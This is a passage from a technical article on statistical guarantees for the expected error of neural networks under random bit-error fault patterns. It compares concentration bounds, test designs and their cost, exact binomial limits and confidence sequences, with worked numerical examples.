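Now take expectations on both sides. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent, so the overlap between rounds does no harm. Each V_m is an average of k independent values between 0 and 1, so each term on the right has an expectation of at most exp(s²/(8k)), and so does their mean. The rest is Hoeffding's proof with k in place of n. Choosing s = 4kε gives

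P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2 · min(n, l) · ε²),

with the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2 · min(n, l))). It is 1.52 points with one million patterns and 21.5 points with 50.

Jensen's inequality handles the million dependent averages without widening the margin. A union bound over the rounds would also be valid, but it would require all one million rounds to stay within the margin. That would replace ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000,000/δ), which is four times as large when δ is 0.01, and so double the margin to 3.03 points.

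*Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (Pitcan, 2017) proves the two-sample version with explicit constants and applies it to the AUC. Its proof averages over all orderings of both samples instead of a single cycle of shifts. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (Clémençon, Bellet and Colin, 2016) uses the same decomposition for any number of samples. *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables* (Janson, 2002) extends the method to any sum whose terms can be split into groups of mutually independent terms, and the bound is tighter when fewer groups are needed. For a table with n columns and l rows, max(n, l) groups are enough, and Janson's theorem then gives exactly the bound above.

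The matching argument improves most on McDiarmid's inequality when there are as many patterns as examples. With 10,000 of each, it reduces the margin from 2.15 points to 1.52, a factor of √2. With 50 or one million patterns, the improvement is less than a tenth of a point.

The difference arises because McDiarmid's inequality allows every example and every pattern to move R̂ by its full share. No network can be that sensitive to both, because the variances of the per-pattern error r(w′) and of q(x, y) add up to at most the variance of a single outcome, which is at most 1/4. If a network's mistakes depend entirely on the fault pattern, for example, r(w′) accounts for all of the outcome's variance and the variance of q(x, y) is zero.

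### Why the smaller sample sets the limit

A cleverer proof could not replace min(n, l) with something much larger, such as the number of entries in the table. Consider again the network that misclassifies every input under half of all fault patterns and none under the others. All columns of its table are identical, so R̂ is the share of harmful patterns among the l that the tester drew, regardless of the size of the test set. With 50 patterns, the probability of drawing 17 or fewer harmful ones is 1.6%. R̂ is then at most 34%, which is at least 16 points below the expected error of 50%. A fixed margin of 16 points would therefore fail for this network in more than 1% of tests, so one that holds with 99% confidence for all networks must be larger.

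The same reasoning applies to the examples. If a network misclassifies half of all inputs and faults never change its answers, all rows of its table are identical, and one million patterns give no more information than one. With 10,000 images, a 99% margin for this network has to be about 1.16 points. A sharper calculation could therefore reduce 21.5 points only to somewhat more than 16, and 1.52 points to no less than 1.16.

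Both networks are extreme cases. Janson points out that his method uses only the independence within groups, so its bound can be looser than necessary where the dependence between terms is weak. In the network with weight clipping, entries in the same row depend on each other very weakly, since the network's error hardly changes from one pattern to the next. Only a bound that uses the measured variance can be tighter as a result.

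### The range-only bounds compared

The table gives each margin in percentage points for n = 10,000 and 99% confidence.

| Bound | Margin | 50 patterns | 10,000 patterns | One million patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 as published | √(L/n) + √(L/l) | 56.28 | 7.43 | 4.09 |
| With the factor of 2 | √(L/(2n)) + √(L/(2l)) | 39.80 | 5.26 | 2.89 |
| With half of δ for the test-set part | √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(2n/δ)/(2l)) | 39.72 | 4.32 | 1.90 |
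| Row averages, no union bound | √(ln(2/δ)/2) · (1/√n + 1/√l) | 24.65 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| McDiarmid's inequality | √(ln(1/δ)/2 · (1/n + 1/l)) | 21.51 | 2.15 | 1.52 |
| Matching argument | √(ln(1/δ)/(2 · min(n, l))) | 21.46 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

Stutz and colleagues calculated that a test set of 100,000 images would reduce their margin to 1.7 points. The matching argument gives a smaller margin than that with the 10,000 images they already had, and 100,000 images would reduce it to 0.48 points. The argument can also restore the guarantee for individual images while widening the margin for the average only slightly. If half of δ goes to the average and half to a union bound over the columns, the million-pattern test gives margins of 1.63 points for R and 0.27 points for each tested image, which all hold jointly with 99% confidence. The published margins are 4.09 and 0.37 points.

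For the network with weight clipping, the million-pattern test now guarantees an expected robust error below 8.7%, compared with 11.3% under Proposition 1. This bound is still too loose to prove that the faults raise the expected error. They raise the measured error by 1.75 points, from 5.44% to 7.19%, but both errors have a margin of 1.52 points, so the expected clean error could be as high as 6.96% and the expected robust error as low as 5.67%.

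With 50 patterns, even the best margin based only on the error's range is too wide to show whether the clipped network or the one with only the robust integer code has the lower expected robust error. That error is below 28.6% for the clipped network and above 10.6% for the other, each with 99% confidence.

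## How many test inputs and fault patterns are needed, and how should they be paired?

The million-pattern test ran the network ten billion times to get a range-only margin of 1.52 points. A tester can get the same margin with 10,000 runs by pairing the images and patterns differently.

### Crossed, fresh-pattern and block designs

A crossed design tries every fault pattern on every image. In a fresh-pattern design, the tester draws a new pattern for each image and runs the network once on that image. No two of the n outcomes share an image or a pattern, so they are independent. Each also has expectation R, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and gives the same bound as for the clean error, 1.52 percentage points for 10,000 images at 99% confidence.

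A block design needs fewer patterns. The tester draws k patterns, splits the images into k equal batches and tests each pattern on a different batch. With 50 patterns and 10,000 images, each pattern gets 200 images. Outcomes within a batch depend on one another because they share a pattern, but the k batch averages are independent values between 0 and 1 with expectation R. Hoeffding's inequality for these averages gives the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)), or 21.46 points for 50 patterns.

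A crossed design with 50 patterns has the same margin but runs the network 50 times as often. Both margins must hold even for a network that fails on every image or on none, depending on the pattern. For such a network, testing one image per pattern gives as much information as testing 10,000.

Stutz and colleagues remark that different images can have different patterns, but their formula cannot capture the benefit. With one pattern per image, l is 1 and the pattern part of their margin is √13.82, or 372 percentage points. The margin is this large because their union bound covers every column separately, and a column with a single entry can be far from its true probability.

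Solving Hoeffding's margin for n gives the number of images that a fresh-pattern test needs for a chosen margin ε:

n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

At 99% confidence, a margin of 5 points requires 922 images, 2 points requires 5,757, and 1 point requires 23,026. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so the smallest margin this bound can give there is 1.52 points. Testing each image with several fault patterns of its own would not lower that margin, because the test would still produce only 10,000 independent values.

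### The price of a fresh pattern

A fresh-pattern test requires computation beyond running the network, because it has to choose which of the 44 million stored bits flip for every image. Even a program that draws only the positions of the flipped bits, instead of a random number for every bit, has to change those bits and rebuild the weights.

Using a fresh fault pattern for each image also prevents batching. Processors can run a network quickly on many images at once because they load each weight once and use it for all of them, which is impossible when each image has its own corrupted weights.

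The published training times give a rough estimate of how long it takes to inject one fault pattern. Training with bit errors processes each batch of 128 images twice, once with intact weights and once with corrupted ones, so it should take about twice as long as ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues found that it took three times as long, which they attribute to their error-injection code, which they had not optimized for speed. Injecting one pattern therefore took about as long as one training pass over 128 images. A training pass consists of a forward pass, which computes the outputs, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, injecting one pattern takes as long as 3 × 128 = 384 forward passes on single images.

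With a price a per injected pattern and a price b per forward pass, the total cost of a test is

cost = a · (number of patterns) + b · (number of forward passes).

The table uses a = 400 and b = 1, so that costs are in forward passes. All tests use the same 10,000 images.

| Design | Patterns | Forward passes | Cost | Range-only margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 50 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 21.46 points |
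| Crossed | 50 | 500,000 | 520,000 | 21.46 points |
| Fresh-pattern | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4.0 million | 1.52 points |
| Crossed | 10,000 | 100 million | 104 million | 1.52 points |
| Crossed | 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 10.4 billion | 1.52 points |

The fresh-pattern test takes about 2,600 times less computation than the million-pattern test and has the same guarantee. It can't process images in batches, but even if a single image took as long as a batch of 128, the total would rise only from 4.0 million to 5.3 million units.

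For a range-only guarantee, the fresh-pattern design takes the least work of the three, however much work each pattern and each network run requires. The matching bound requires as many patterns and as many images as Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trials. The fresh-pattern design uses that many of each and runs the network only once per pair.

However, a fresh-pattern test gives only one outcome per chip and one per image, so unlike a crossed test, it can't show how the error varies from chip to chip or which images are most vulnerable.

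### Where the variance comes from

To see how much the measurement of a particular network really varies, we can split each outcome into four parts. Let Z_ij be 1 if the network with pattern i misclassifies image j, and 0 otherwise. Then

Z_ij = R + [r(w′_i) − R] + [q_j − R] + E_ij.

The first bracket is how much worse or better pattern i is than the average pattern, and the second is how much harder or easier image j is than the average image. The remainder, E_ij, is called the interaction. It is large when a pattern damages the recognition of some images but not others.

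The three random parts have variances σ²_pattern, σ²_input and σ²_interaction. The interaction has expectation zero for any fixed pattern and for any fixed image, so it is uncorrelated with the other two parts, and the interactions of different pairs are uncorrelated with one another. The three variances add up to the variance of a single outcome, which is R(1 − R) because the outcome is 0 or 1 with expectation R.

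Averaging over a full table averages the pattern part over l values, the input part over n values and the interaction over nl values. For the crossed design,

Var(R̂) = σ²_pattern/l + σ²_input/n + σ²_interaction/(nl).

In a fresh-pattern design, all three parts take n different values, so

Var(R̂) = (σ²_pattern + σ²_input + σ²_interaction)/n = R(1 − R)/n.

A block design has only k different patterns but n different images and n different pairs:

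Var(R̂) = σ²_pattern/k + (σ²_input + σ²_interaction)/n.

Statisticians call data of this kind crossed random effects. Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, derived a formula that covers all three designs and any other way of filling part of the table. For N trials, in the present notation, it is

Var(R̂) = (ν_pattern · σ²_pattern + ν_input · σ²_input + σ²_interaction)/N.

Here ν_pattern is the average number of trials that share a pattern with a given trial, counting the trial itself, and ν_input is the same average for images. In the crossed test with 50 patterns, ν_pattern is 10,000 and ν_input is 50. In a fresh-pattern test, both are 1. Owen's model assumes that the effects are independent, but his proof of the formula needs only that they are uncorrelated.

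In his example of 100 million Netflix film ratings, ν is about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. Treating the ratings as independent amounts to setting both values to 1, which severely understates the variance.

Batches should also be equal in size, because unequal batches increase the variance given by the formula. Suppose that one of 50 patterns gets half of the 10,000 images and the other 49 share the rest equally. Then ν_pattern rises from 200 to about 2,550, and the pattern part of the variance is about as large as if the test had used only four patterns.

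### Filling only part of the table

An incomplete U-statistic averages over only some of the possible combinations, and the set it uses is called its design. In *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs*, Miglioli and Awan (2025) study designs in which every observation occurs equally often. For averages over pairs from a single sample, these designs have the smallest possible variance for the number of pairs they use. They note that researchers usually pick combinations at random because that is easier, and accept a larger variance.

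Clémençon and colleagues give the variance for random picks. If a tester draws B cells from the table at random, with replacement, the result is

(1 − 1/B) · Var(crossed) + R(1 − R)/B.

For the network trained with bit errors, the average error over 10,000 pattern-image pairs, drawn at random from 50 fault patterns and 10,000 images, has a standard error (the standard deviation of the average) of 0.32 to 0.35 points. A block design with the same numbers of patterns and runs has a standard error of 0.25 points. The block design uses each image once, while the random draw leaves out about 37% of the images and uses others several times.

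Using the 10,000 runs on a smaller but complete grid of 50 patterns and 200 images would be even worse, because it would raise the standard error to between 1.4 and 1.8 points. Clémençon and colleagues compare the two approaches for programs that learn by minimizing such averages, and also recommend spreading the computation over all the data instead of using every combination from a small subsample.

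Some designs fall between block and crossed. *Trade-offs in Large-Scale Distributed Tuplewise Estimation and Learning* (2019) studies averages over pairs of data points when the data are divided among several computers. Each computer averages only the pairs it can form from its own share, and redistributing the data creates new pairs but takes more computation. After a block test, a tester can likewise reshuffle the images among the 50 patterns and run the test again. If the patterns stay the same, this reduces only the interaction part of the variance. New patterns also reduce the pattern part, and they require no extra computation if the simulation has to inject the faults again for each round anyway.

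### What the published spreads imply

The published measurements include the standard deviation s of the error across patterns, with the images held fixed. This is not quite σ_pattern, because each pattern's average over n images also contains an average of n interactions. On average over test sets,

s² = σ²_pattern + σ²_interaction/n.

Dividing s² by l gives exactly the two terms of the crossed variance that depend on the number of patterns. The variance of R̂ is therefore s²/l + σ²_input/n, and the first term can be calculated directly from the published figures.

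For the network trained with bit errors, s is 0.15 points, and 50 patterns contribute only 0.02 points to the standard error. The images contribute at most √(R(1 − R)/n), or 0.25 points. More patterns barely help, because the standard error would be at most 0.29 points with a single pattern and could still be 0.25 points with infinitely many.

The spread also limits the interaction variance, since σ²_interaction/n cannot exceed s². For this network, the interaction variance is at most 10,000 × 0.0015² = 0.0225. The total variance, R(1 − R), is 0.0628, so differences between images account for at least 0.040, which is most of it. They contribute between 0.20 and 0.25 points to the standard error. A large contribution from images is expected, because the network's error is already 5.42% without faults.

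The network with only the robust integer code, by contrast, has a spread of 6.35 points, so 50 patterns contribute 0.90 points to the standard error and the images at most 0.47. More patterns are worth the effort here until the two contributions are equal, which happens when s²/l = R(1 − R)/n. That gives l ≈ 185 if the images contribute the full 0.47 points, and more if they contribute less. With 185 patterns the standard error is at most 0.66 points, compared with 1.01 for 50 patterns.

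The table gives the standard error of each design with 10,000 images, in points. The ranges reflect the unknown split between images and interaction.

| Network | Crossed, 50 patterns | Block, 50 patterns | Fresh-pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust integer code only | 0.90 to 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.47 |
| With weight clipping | 0.17 to 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| With clipping and bit errors in training | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

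For the two clipped networks, the block design is nearly as precise as the crossed design but uses a fiftieth of the runs. It is as precise as the fresh-pattern design and needs only 50 injections instead of 10,000. Its weakness is in what it can guarantee, because a standard error describes how much the average typically varies, and a tester who knows only the range of the outcomes cannot rule out a much larger standard error.

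### Solving the cost model

For a block design, the variance formula and the two prices together determine the best batch size. Let m be the number of images per pattern and write τ² for R(1 − R) − σ²_pattern, the variance that remains once the pattern is fixed. Each pattern then costs a + bm and the variance of R̂ is (σ²_pattern + τ²/m)/k. The product of total cost and variance does not depend on k:

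(a + bm) · (σ²_pattern + τ²/m).

Multiplying out leaves two terms that change with m, namely bm · σ²_pattern and aτ²/m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, that is, when

m = √((a/b) · τ²/σ²_pattern).

Batches should be larger when injecting a pattern takes more compute, and when patterns differ little in their effect. For the network with only the robust integer code, τ² is about 0.213 and σ²_pattern about 0.0040. If injecting a pattern takes 400 times as much compute as testing one image, the best batch for this network has 146 images. For the network trained with bit errors, the best batch at the same ratio has at least 3,340 images, so a test set of 10,000 should be split among about three patterns.

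Suppose a tester wants a standard error of 0.6 points for the network with only the robust integer code. If labelled images are plentiful, the best solution is 153 patterns with 146 images each, at a cost of about 84,000 forward passes. This takes more than 22,000 images. With only 10,000, the images and interactions already contribute τ²/n to the variance, and the patterns have to fit into what is left:

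k = σ²_pattern/(0.006² − τ²/n) ≈ 276.

Each pattern then gets about 36 images, and the total work rises to about 120,000 units. A fresh-pattern test would need 6,042 images and 2.4 million units of work. A crossed test would need 113 to 276 patterns, depending on how much the images contribute, and 1.2 to 2.9 million units of work.

This ranking reverses the one for range-only guarantees, where the fresh-pattern design took the least effort. A range-only bound must cover a network with τ² = 0, for which the formula gives the smallest possible batches, one image per pattern. The block design takes less effort here only because the tester knows that real patterns differ much less in their effect than they would in such a network.

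### Choosing the design from a pilot run

A tester with a new network doesn't have this knowledge and can get it from a small crossed test. Three quantities from the table of outcomes are enough: the sample variance V_row of the row averages, the sample variance V_col of the column averages, and the residual mean square

V_res = Σ (Z_ij − row average i − column average j + R̂)² / ((l − 1)(n − 1)).

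V_res estimates σ²_interaction. Since each row average contains n interactions and each column average contains l, V_row − V_res/n estimates σ²_pattern and V_col − V_res/l estimates σ²_input.

The invented table with four fault patterns and five inputs has V_row = 0.080, V_col = 0.144 and V_res = 0.108. The estimated variance components are 0.058 for the patterns, 0.117 for the inputs and 0.108 for their interaction. From these estimates, the formula for the crossed design gives a standard error of 21 percentage points, compared with only 11 if the 20 entries were treated as independent.

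The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no variance formula. It estimates the variability of an average by drawing new data sets from the measured one. Drawing individual entries would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent, so Owen draws rows and columns separately and keeps the entries where they cross. He cites earlier work by McCullagh showing that no bootstrap can be exact for such data, but this one tends to overestimate the variability. For the network trained with bit errors and 50 patterns, his formula implies a standard error about 2 to 3% too large.

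The whole procedure then has five steps:

1. Decide whether the result must hold for any network whatsoever. If so, use fresh patterns with n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) images, and skip the pilot.
2. Otherwise run a crossed pilot, for example with 20 patterns and 500 images. At the prices above it costs 18,000 forward passes. Take the images from a set that the final test will not use, so that the pilot's results cannot influence the final average.
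3. Estimate the three variances, and time the injections and the forward passes to find a/b. An estimate of σ²_pattern near or below zero means that the differences between patterns are too small for the pilot to detect.
4. If only the average matters, use a block design. Calculate the best batch size m, or, if images are scarce, use all of them and solve for k. If the error of individual chips or images matters too, use a crossed design and stop adding patterns once s²/l is well below σ²_input/n.
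5. Draw new patterns for the final test, and use more than the formula asks for if it asks for only a handful.

The last step protects against rare patterns that a pilot will probably not include. Suppose that one pattern in a thousand raises a network's error from 7% to 90%. A pilot with 20 patterns has a 98% chance of including none of these, in which case its estimate of σ²_pattern will be far too low. The true value is about 0.0007, which gives an average over 50 patterns a standard error of 0.37 percentage points, whereas the pilot's estimate might have implied 0.02.

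## Can the measured spread and a low error rate give a tighter guarantee?

For the network trained with bit errors and tested on 10,000 images and one million fault patterns, taking the low error rate into account reduces the 99% limit on R from 8.2% to about 7.5%. With 50 patterns, using the measured errors reduces the limit from 28.2% to 17.3%. No valid method could bring it below about 14% with so few patterns, because all 50 could be harmless even if rare patterns ruin the network.

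### What range-only bounds leave out

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4. For a network that misclassifies 6.73% of its inputs, the variance of an outcome is only about 0.063, a quarter of that. The margin is roughly proportional to the square root of the variance, so Hoeffding's margin is about twice as wide as it needs to be here.

The range-only margin is much looser for the fault patterns. Across patterns, this network's average error on the test images has a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, whereas the range alone would allow up to 50 points. An average over one million patterns therefore typically differs from its expectation by 0.00015 points, but the range-only margin is 0.16 points, about a thousand times as much.

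In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis give the same reason for loose bounds in classification theory, where the simplest proofs replace the variance of the estimated error with a constant.

### The empirical Bernstein inequality

Bennett's inequality includes the variance. Let Z₁, …, Z_n be independent values between 0 and 1 with the same distribution and variance σ². With confidence 1 − δ,

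expectation − mean ≤ √(2σ² · ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The first term is proportional to σ and equals Hoeffding's margin when σ² = 1/4. The second term allows for rare large values, which can move the expectation while hardly changing the variance.

A tester doesn't know σ², so Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance V. They proved that, with confidence 1 − δ,

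expectation − mean ≤ √(2V · ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The proof allots half of δ to Bennett's inequality and the other half to the chance that V is too far below the true variance. With confidence 1 − δ/2, the true standard deviation is at most √V + √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)). Putting this bound into Bennett's first term adds at most 2 · ln(2/δ)/(n − 1) to the margin. Bennett's second term adds ln(2/δ)/(3n), and the factor 7/3 is the sum of 2 and 1/3.

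To apply the inequality to the fault patterns, we hold the images fixed and use the row averages, whose expectation is q̄, the error on these images averaged over all patterns. We allot half of δ = 0.01 to this part, so the logarithm is ln(2/0.005) ≈ 5.99. With one million patterns and a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the first term is 0.0005 points and the second is 0.0014. The pattern part of the margin is therefore about 0.002 points, compared with 0.16 for the range-only bound.

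The same inequality is less useful for the images. It needs the variance of the probabilities q_j, which Stutz and colleagues did not publish. The published figures imply a variance between about 0.040 and 0.063, so the margin would be between 0.83 and 1.01 points.

### The relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound

The low error rate alone gives a margin of 0.85 points for the images, without any information about their spread. This works because the variance cannot exceed R(1 − R), which is small when R is small. The bound uses the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two probabilities a and b are:

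kl(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

It is zero when a = b, and the same difference between a and b counts for more near 0 or 1 than near 1/2. For independent values between 0 and 1 with expectation R, and any a below R,

P(mean ≤ a) ≤ exp(−n · kl(a, R)).

Hoeffding also proved this stronger form in his 1963 paper. His better-known inequality follows from it because kl(a, b) is always at least 2(a − b)².

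The two proofs differ in how they bound each factor in the product of expectations. Hoeffding's lemma gives a bound of exp(s²/8), whatever the expectation of Z is. The sharper proof uses the fact that exp(−sz) lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints between z = 0 and z = 1. The expectation of exp(−sZ) is therefore at most 1 − R + R · exp(−s), which depends on R. The best choice of s then gives the relative entropy in the exponent.

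The upper limit on R is the largest value for which n · kl(mean, R) is at most ln(1/δ). A computer finds it by trial and error. A slightly wider limit has a closed formula:

R ≤ mean + √(2 · mean · ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 · ln(1/δ)/n.

As the measured error approaches zero, the middle term disappears and the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

In the running example, R̂ is 6.73% and the pattern part adds 0.002 percentage points, so q̄ is at most 6.732%. The other half of δ gives ln(1/0.005) ≈ 5.30. Solving 10,000 · kl(0.06732, R) = 5.30 gives R = 7.58%. The expected robust error is therefore below about 7.6% with 99% confidence, which is a tighter bound than the 10.8% from Proposition 1.

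We don't need to divide δ when there are so many patterns. Pitcan shows that the matching argument also works for every bound whose proof limits the expectation of an exponential, including the Chernoff bound. The Chernoff bound for min(n, l) independent trials therefore holds for the crossed table too, and solving 10,000 · kl(0.0673, R) = ln(100) for R gives a limit of 7.52%.

### Exact binomial limits

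A fresh-pattern test, in which every image has its own fault pattern, allows a still tighter limit. Its n outcomes are independent zeros and ones, so the number of errors X has a binomial distribution, and a computer can calculate its probabilities exactly instead of bounding them. The upper limit is the error rate R at which X or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ_{k=0}^{X} C(n, k) · R^k · (1 − R)^(n−k) = δ.

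C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. The solution is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters X + 1 and n − X, which statistical software can compute. *Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm* (2024) traces this method to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and explains that it is called "exact" because it is valid for every n.

Nobody has published a test of this network on fresh patterns, so this example is hypothetical. If 10,000 fresh pairs produced 673 errors, the exact upper limit on the expected error rate would be 7.34% with 99% confidence. The upper end of a two-sided interval would be 7.40%, because half of δ goes to the lower end. For the same count, the Chernoff bound gives 7.52% and Hoeffding's inequality gives 8.25%.

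Exact limits help most when the error rate is close to 0 or 1. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) compares them with limits on the mean of a continuous score. One of its simulations used a threshold to turn scores into zeros and ones. When the threshold was far enough from the average score, the exact method had a smaller error with 100 samples than Bernstein's inequality had with 250.

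The method applies to the clean error but not to the total count in a crossed test, whose entries are not independent. The network with weight clipping misclassified 544 of 10,000 images without faults, so its expected clean error is below 5.99% with 99% confidence. Its measured robust error in the million-pattern test was 7.19%, so by the Chernoff bound in the opposite direction, its expected robust error is above 6.43%. Both limits hold together with at least 98% confidence, so the faults raise this network's expected error, which the range-only bounds could not establish.

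### Fifty harmless patterns and a rare catastrophe

With 50 patterns, the empirical Bernstein inequality does not give a tighter guarantee. The network trained with bit errors had a measured error of 6.71%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points across the 50 patterns. The first term of the margin is only 0.05 points, but the second is 7 · 5.99/(3 · 49) ≈ 0.285, or 28.5 points, which already exceeds the range-only margin of 23.0 points for the same part. Reducing the second term to 1 point would take about 1,400 patterns, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 14,000.

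Some of this width is unavoidable. A network could have an error of 6.71% under 99% of fault patterns and 90% under the remaining 1%, which would make its expected robust error 7.54%. The probability that 50 random patterns include none from that 1% is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Most tests would therefore produce 50 error rates near 6.71%, with a tiny standard deviation.

Suppose instead that the catastrophic share is 8.8%. The expected robust error rises to 14.0%, but the probability that 50 patterns include no catastrophic ones is still 0.912^50 ≈ 1%. A bound with 99% confidence may fail in at most 1% of tests, so after 50 harmless patterns it has to allow for a network like this one. Its margin must therefore be at least about 7 percentage points. Using the measured spread cannot lower this minimum, because the harmless patterns have the same spread whether or not catastrophic ones exist.

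A simple product gets close to this minimum. Write r̂_i for the average error in row i. With the images fixed, the values 1 − r̂_i are independent with expectation 1 − q̄, so their product has expectation (1 − q̄)^l. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random value exceeds 1/δ times its expectation with probability at most δ. Taking the l-th root gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

q̄ ≤ 1 − δ^(1/l) · G,

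where G is the geometric mean of the values 1 − r̂_i. For 50 patterns with errors very close to 6.71%, G is about 0.933, and the limit on q̄ is 14.9% at 99% confidence. This is exactly the expected error of a network for which 8.8% of patterns push the error to 100%, so a better proof could not lower the limit.

Some of δ must also be set aside for the images. With half for each part, q̄ is at most 16.1%, and the Chernoff bound raises the limit on R to 17.3%. The table compares the limits for the network trained with bit errors, all at 99% confidence with 10,000 images.

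| Method | Limit on R, 50 patterns | Limit on R, one million patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | 63.0% | 10.8% |
| Matching argument, range only | 28.2% | 8.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein for patterns, Chernoff for images | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| Matching argument with Chernoff | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| Product for patterns, Chernoff for images | 17.3% | 7.6% |

With 5,000 patterns and the same narrow spread, the product would add only 0.1 points for the patterns, so a tester who wants a guarantee for a network like this one has little reason to simulate a million.

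A product also gives a lower limit on q̄. The row averages have expectation q̄, so q̄ is at least δ^(1/l) times their geometric mean. For the network with only the robust integer code, 50 patterns gave an average of 32.05% and a standard deviation of 6 points. The geometric mean is then probably about 31.5%, provided that no single pattern gave an error close to zero, and the expected robust error is above about 27%. For the network with weight clipping, the upper limit from the same 50 patterns is 17.7%. The 50 patterns of the main experiments are therefore enough to show that weight clipping lowers the expected robust error, which no bound based only on the range of the errors could show.

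### Normal approximations and the bootstrap

Published error bars usually treat R̂ as normally distributed instead of using either of these methods. For one-sided 99% confidence, the upper limit is R̂ plus 2.33 standard errors. In the hypothetical fresh-pattern test, this gives 6.73 + 2.33 · 0.25 = 7.31%, almost the same as the exact limit of 7.34%.

The normal approximation is often very good. Pitcan drew 200,000 samples of uniformly distributed numbers and recorded how far each sample's variance lay from the true variance. With 5,000 numbers per sample, 95% of the deviations were below 0.0021. The normal approximation also gave 0.0021, while Bernstein's inequality gave 0.0058 and Hoeffding's gave 0.0136. However, the two inequalities must also hold for distributions with rare extreme values, which uniform numbers don't produce.

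The normal approximation fails for the network with 1% catastrophic patterns. A sample of 50 patterns has a 60% chance of including none of the catastrophic ones. The standard error is then at most about 0.25 points, and the nominal 99% limit is typically about 7.3% or lower, although R is 7.54%. Allowing for chance variation in the images, this limit would be too low in at least half of all tests.

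Owen's bootstrap, which resamples rows and columns, fails on the same samples. If the measured table has no row with a catastrophic pattern, no resampled table has one either, and the method's slight overestimate of the variance does not make up for the missing row.

Both methods are reasonable when the sample is large enough to include the patterns that matter. The million-pattern test is reassuring for the network trained with bit errors, because with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, at most three of the million patterns could have an error of 90%. For 50 patterns, a normal or bootstrap interval describes the uncertainty only if the unseen patterns resemble the seen ones.

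### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

A tester may want to save time by watching the results and stopping once they are precise enough. This does no harm if the margin depends only on n and l, because its width is then known before the test. A variance-adaptive margin depends on the outcomes, so it narrows early when the first patterns happen to be harmless or the first images easy. Stopping at that point favors samples with unusually low error.

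Suppose that R is 10% and a tester runs fresh pairs one at a time, recomputes the exact 99% limit after each, and stops as soon as the limit falls below 10%. The tester stops after 44 pairs if there are no errors, after 64 if there is one, and after 81 if there are two. The probability of having stopped with a false limit is 0.97% by pair 44, 1.55% by pair 64 and 1.99% by pair 81. Each limit taken alone is wrong at most 1% of the time, but by pair 81 the tester has had three chances to get a wrong one. If the test could go on forever, it would be certain to produce a false limit eventually.

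In many tests, it is easy to let the results decide when to stop sampling. For example, the tester in a crossed test may keep adding patterns until their contribution to the standard error is small. The average may still be a good estimate, but a bound that assumes a fixed sample size no longer has its stated confidence.

A tester who plans the checks in advance can fix this by dividing δ among them. With ten checks, one after every 1,000 fresh pairs, each gets δ = 0.001, and the tester may stop at any of them. If the final count is 673 errors in 10,000, the Chernoff limit is 7.70%, instead of 7.52% for a single check.

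To check an unlimited number of times, the tester needs a time-uniform bound, which holds at all sample sizes at once with a total failure probability of δ. The resulting intervals form a confidence sequence. One way to construct it uses Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole process. If a non-negative quantity starts at 1 and its expected next value, given everything so far, always equals its present value, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

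For fresh pairs, a suitable quantity compares the true error rate with all possible alternatives. After t pairs with X errors, take the probability of the observed sequence under an error rate u, divide it by its probability under R, and average the ratio over all u between 0 and 1. The result is

1 / ((t + 1) · b(X; t, R)),

where b(X; t, R) is the binomial probability of exactly X errors in t trials. By Ville's inequality, (t + 1) · b(X; t, R) therefore stays above δ for every t, with confidence 1 − δ. The upper limit after any number of pairs is the largest R that satisfies this condition. For 673 errors in 10,000 pairs, it is 7.89%, about half a point above the exact limit for a sample size fixed in advance. In the example with small numbers, a tester without any errors would have to continue for 87 pairs instead of 44 before claiming an error rate below 10%.

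The product bound for fault patterns is already time-uniform. With the images fixed, the running product of (1 − r̂_i)/(1 − q̄) over the patterns satisfies the conditions of Ville's inequality. A tester can therefore add patterns one by one, compute the limit on q̄ after each, and stop at any point without widening the margin.

Other kinds of robustness tests already use sequential methods. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often small random changes to a prompt, such as typos, leave the images from a text-to-image model essentially unchanged. Generating images is slow, so for each altered prompt it compares the images in stages and stops once the result is clear. To decide how many altered prompts to try, it uses adaptive concentration inequalities, which remain valid when the results determine the sample size.

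## What does a bound on the average say about one device or a rare failure?

An expected robust error of 7% can mean that every chip misclassifies 7% of its inputs, or that 93% of chips never make a mistake and the other 7% misclassify every input. R is the same in both cases, so even a perfect estimate of it would not distinguish between them. Whether the difference matters depends on how long a fault pattern lasts.

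If the faults are transient and a device gets a new pattern for every input, its error rate approaches R in the long run, so R describes a single device as well as a fleet. If the faults are persistent, R is only a fleet average. Each device keeps its own per-pattern error r(w′), however high, for as long as it runs at that voltage.

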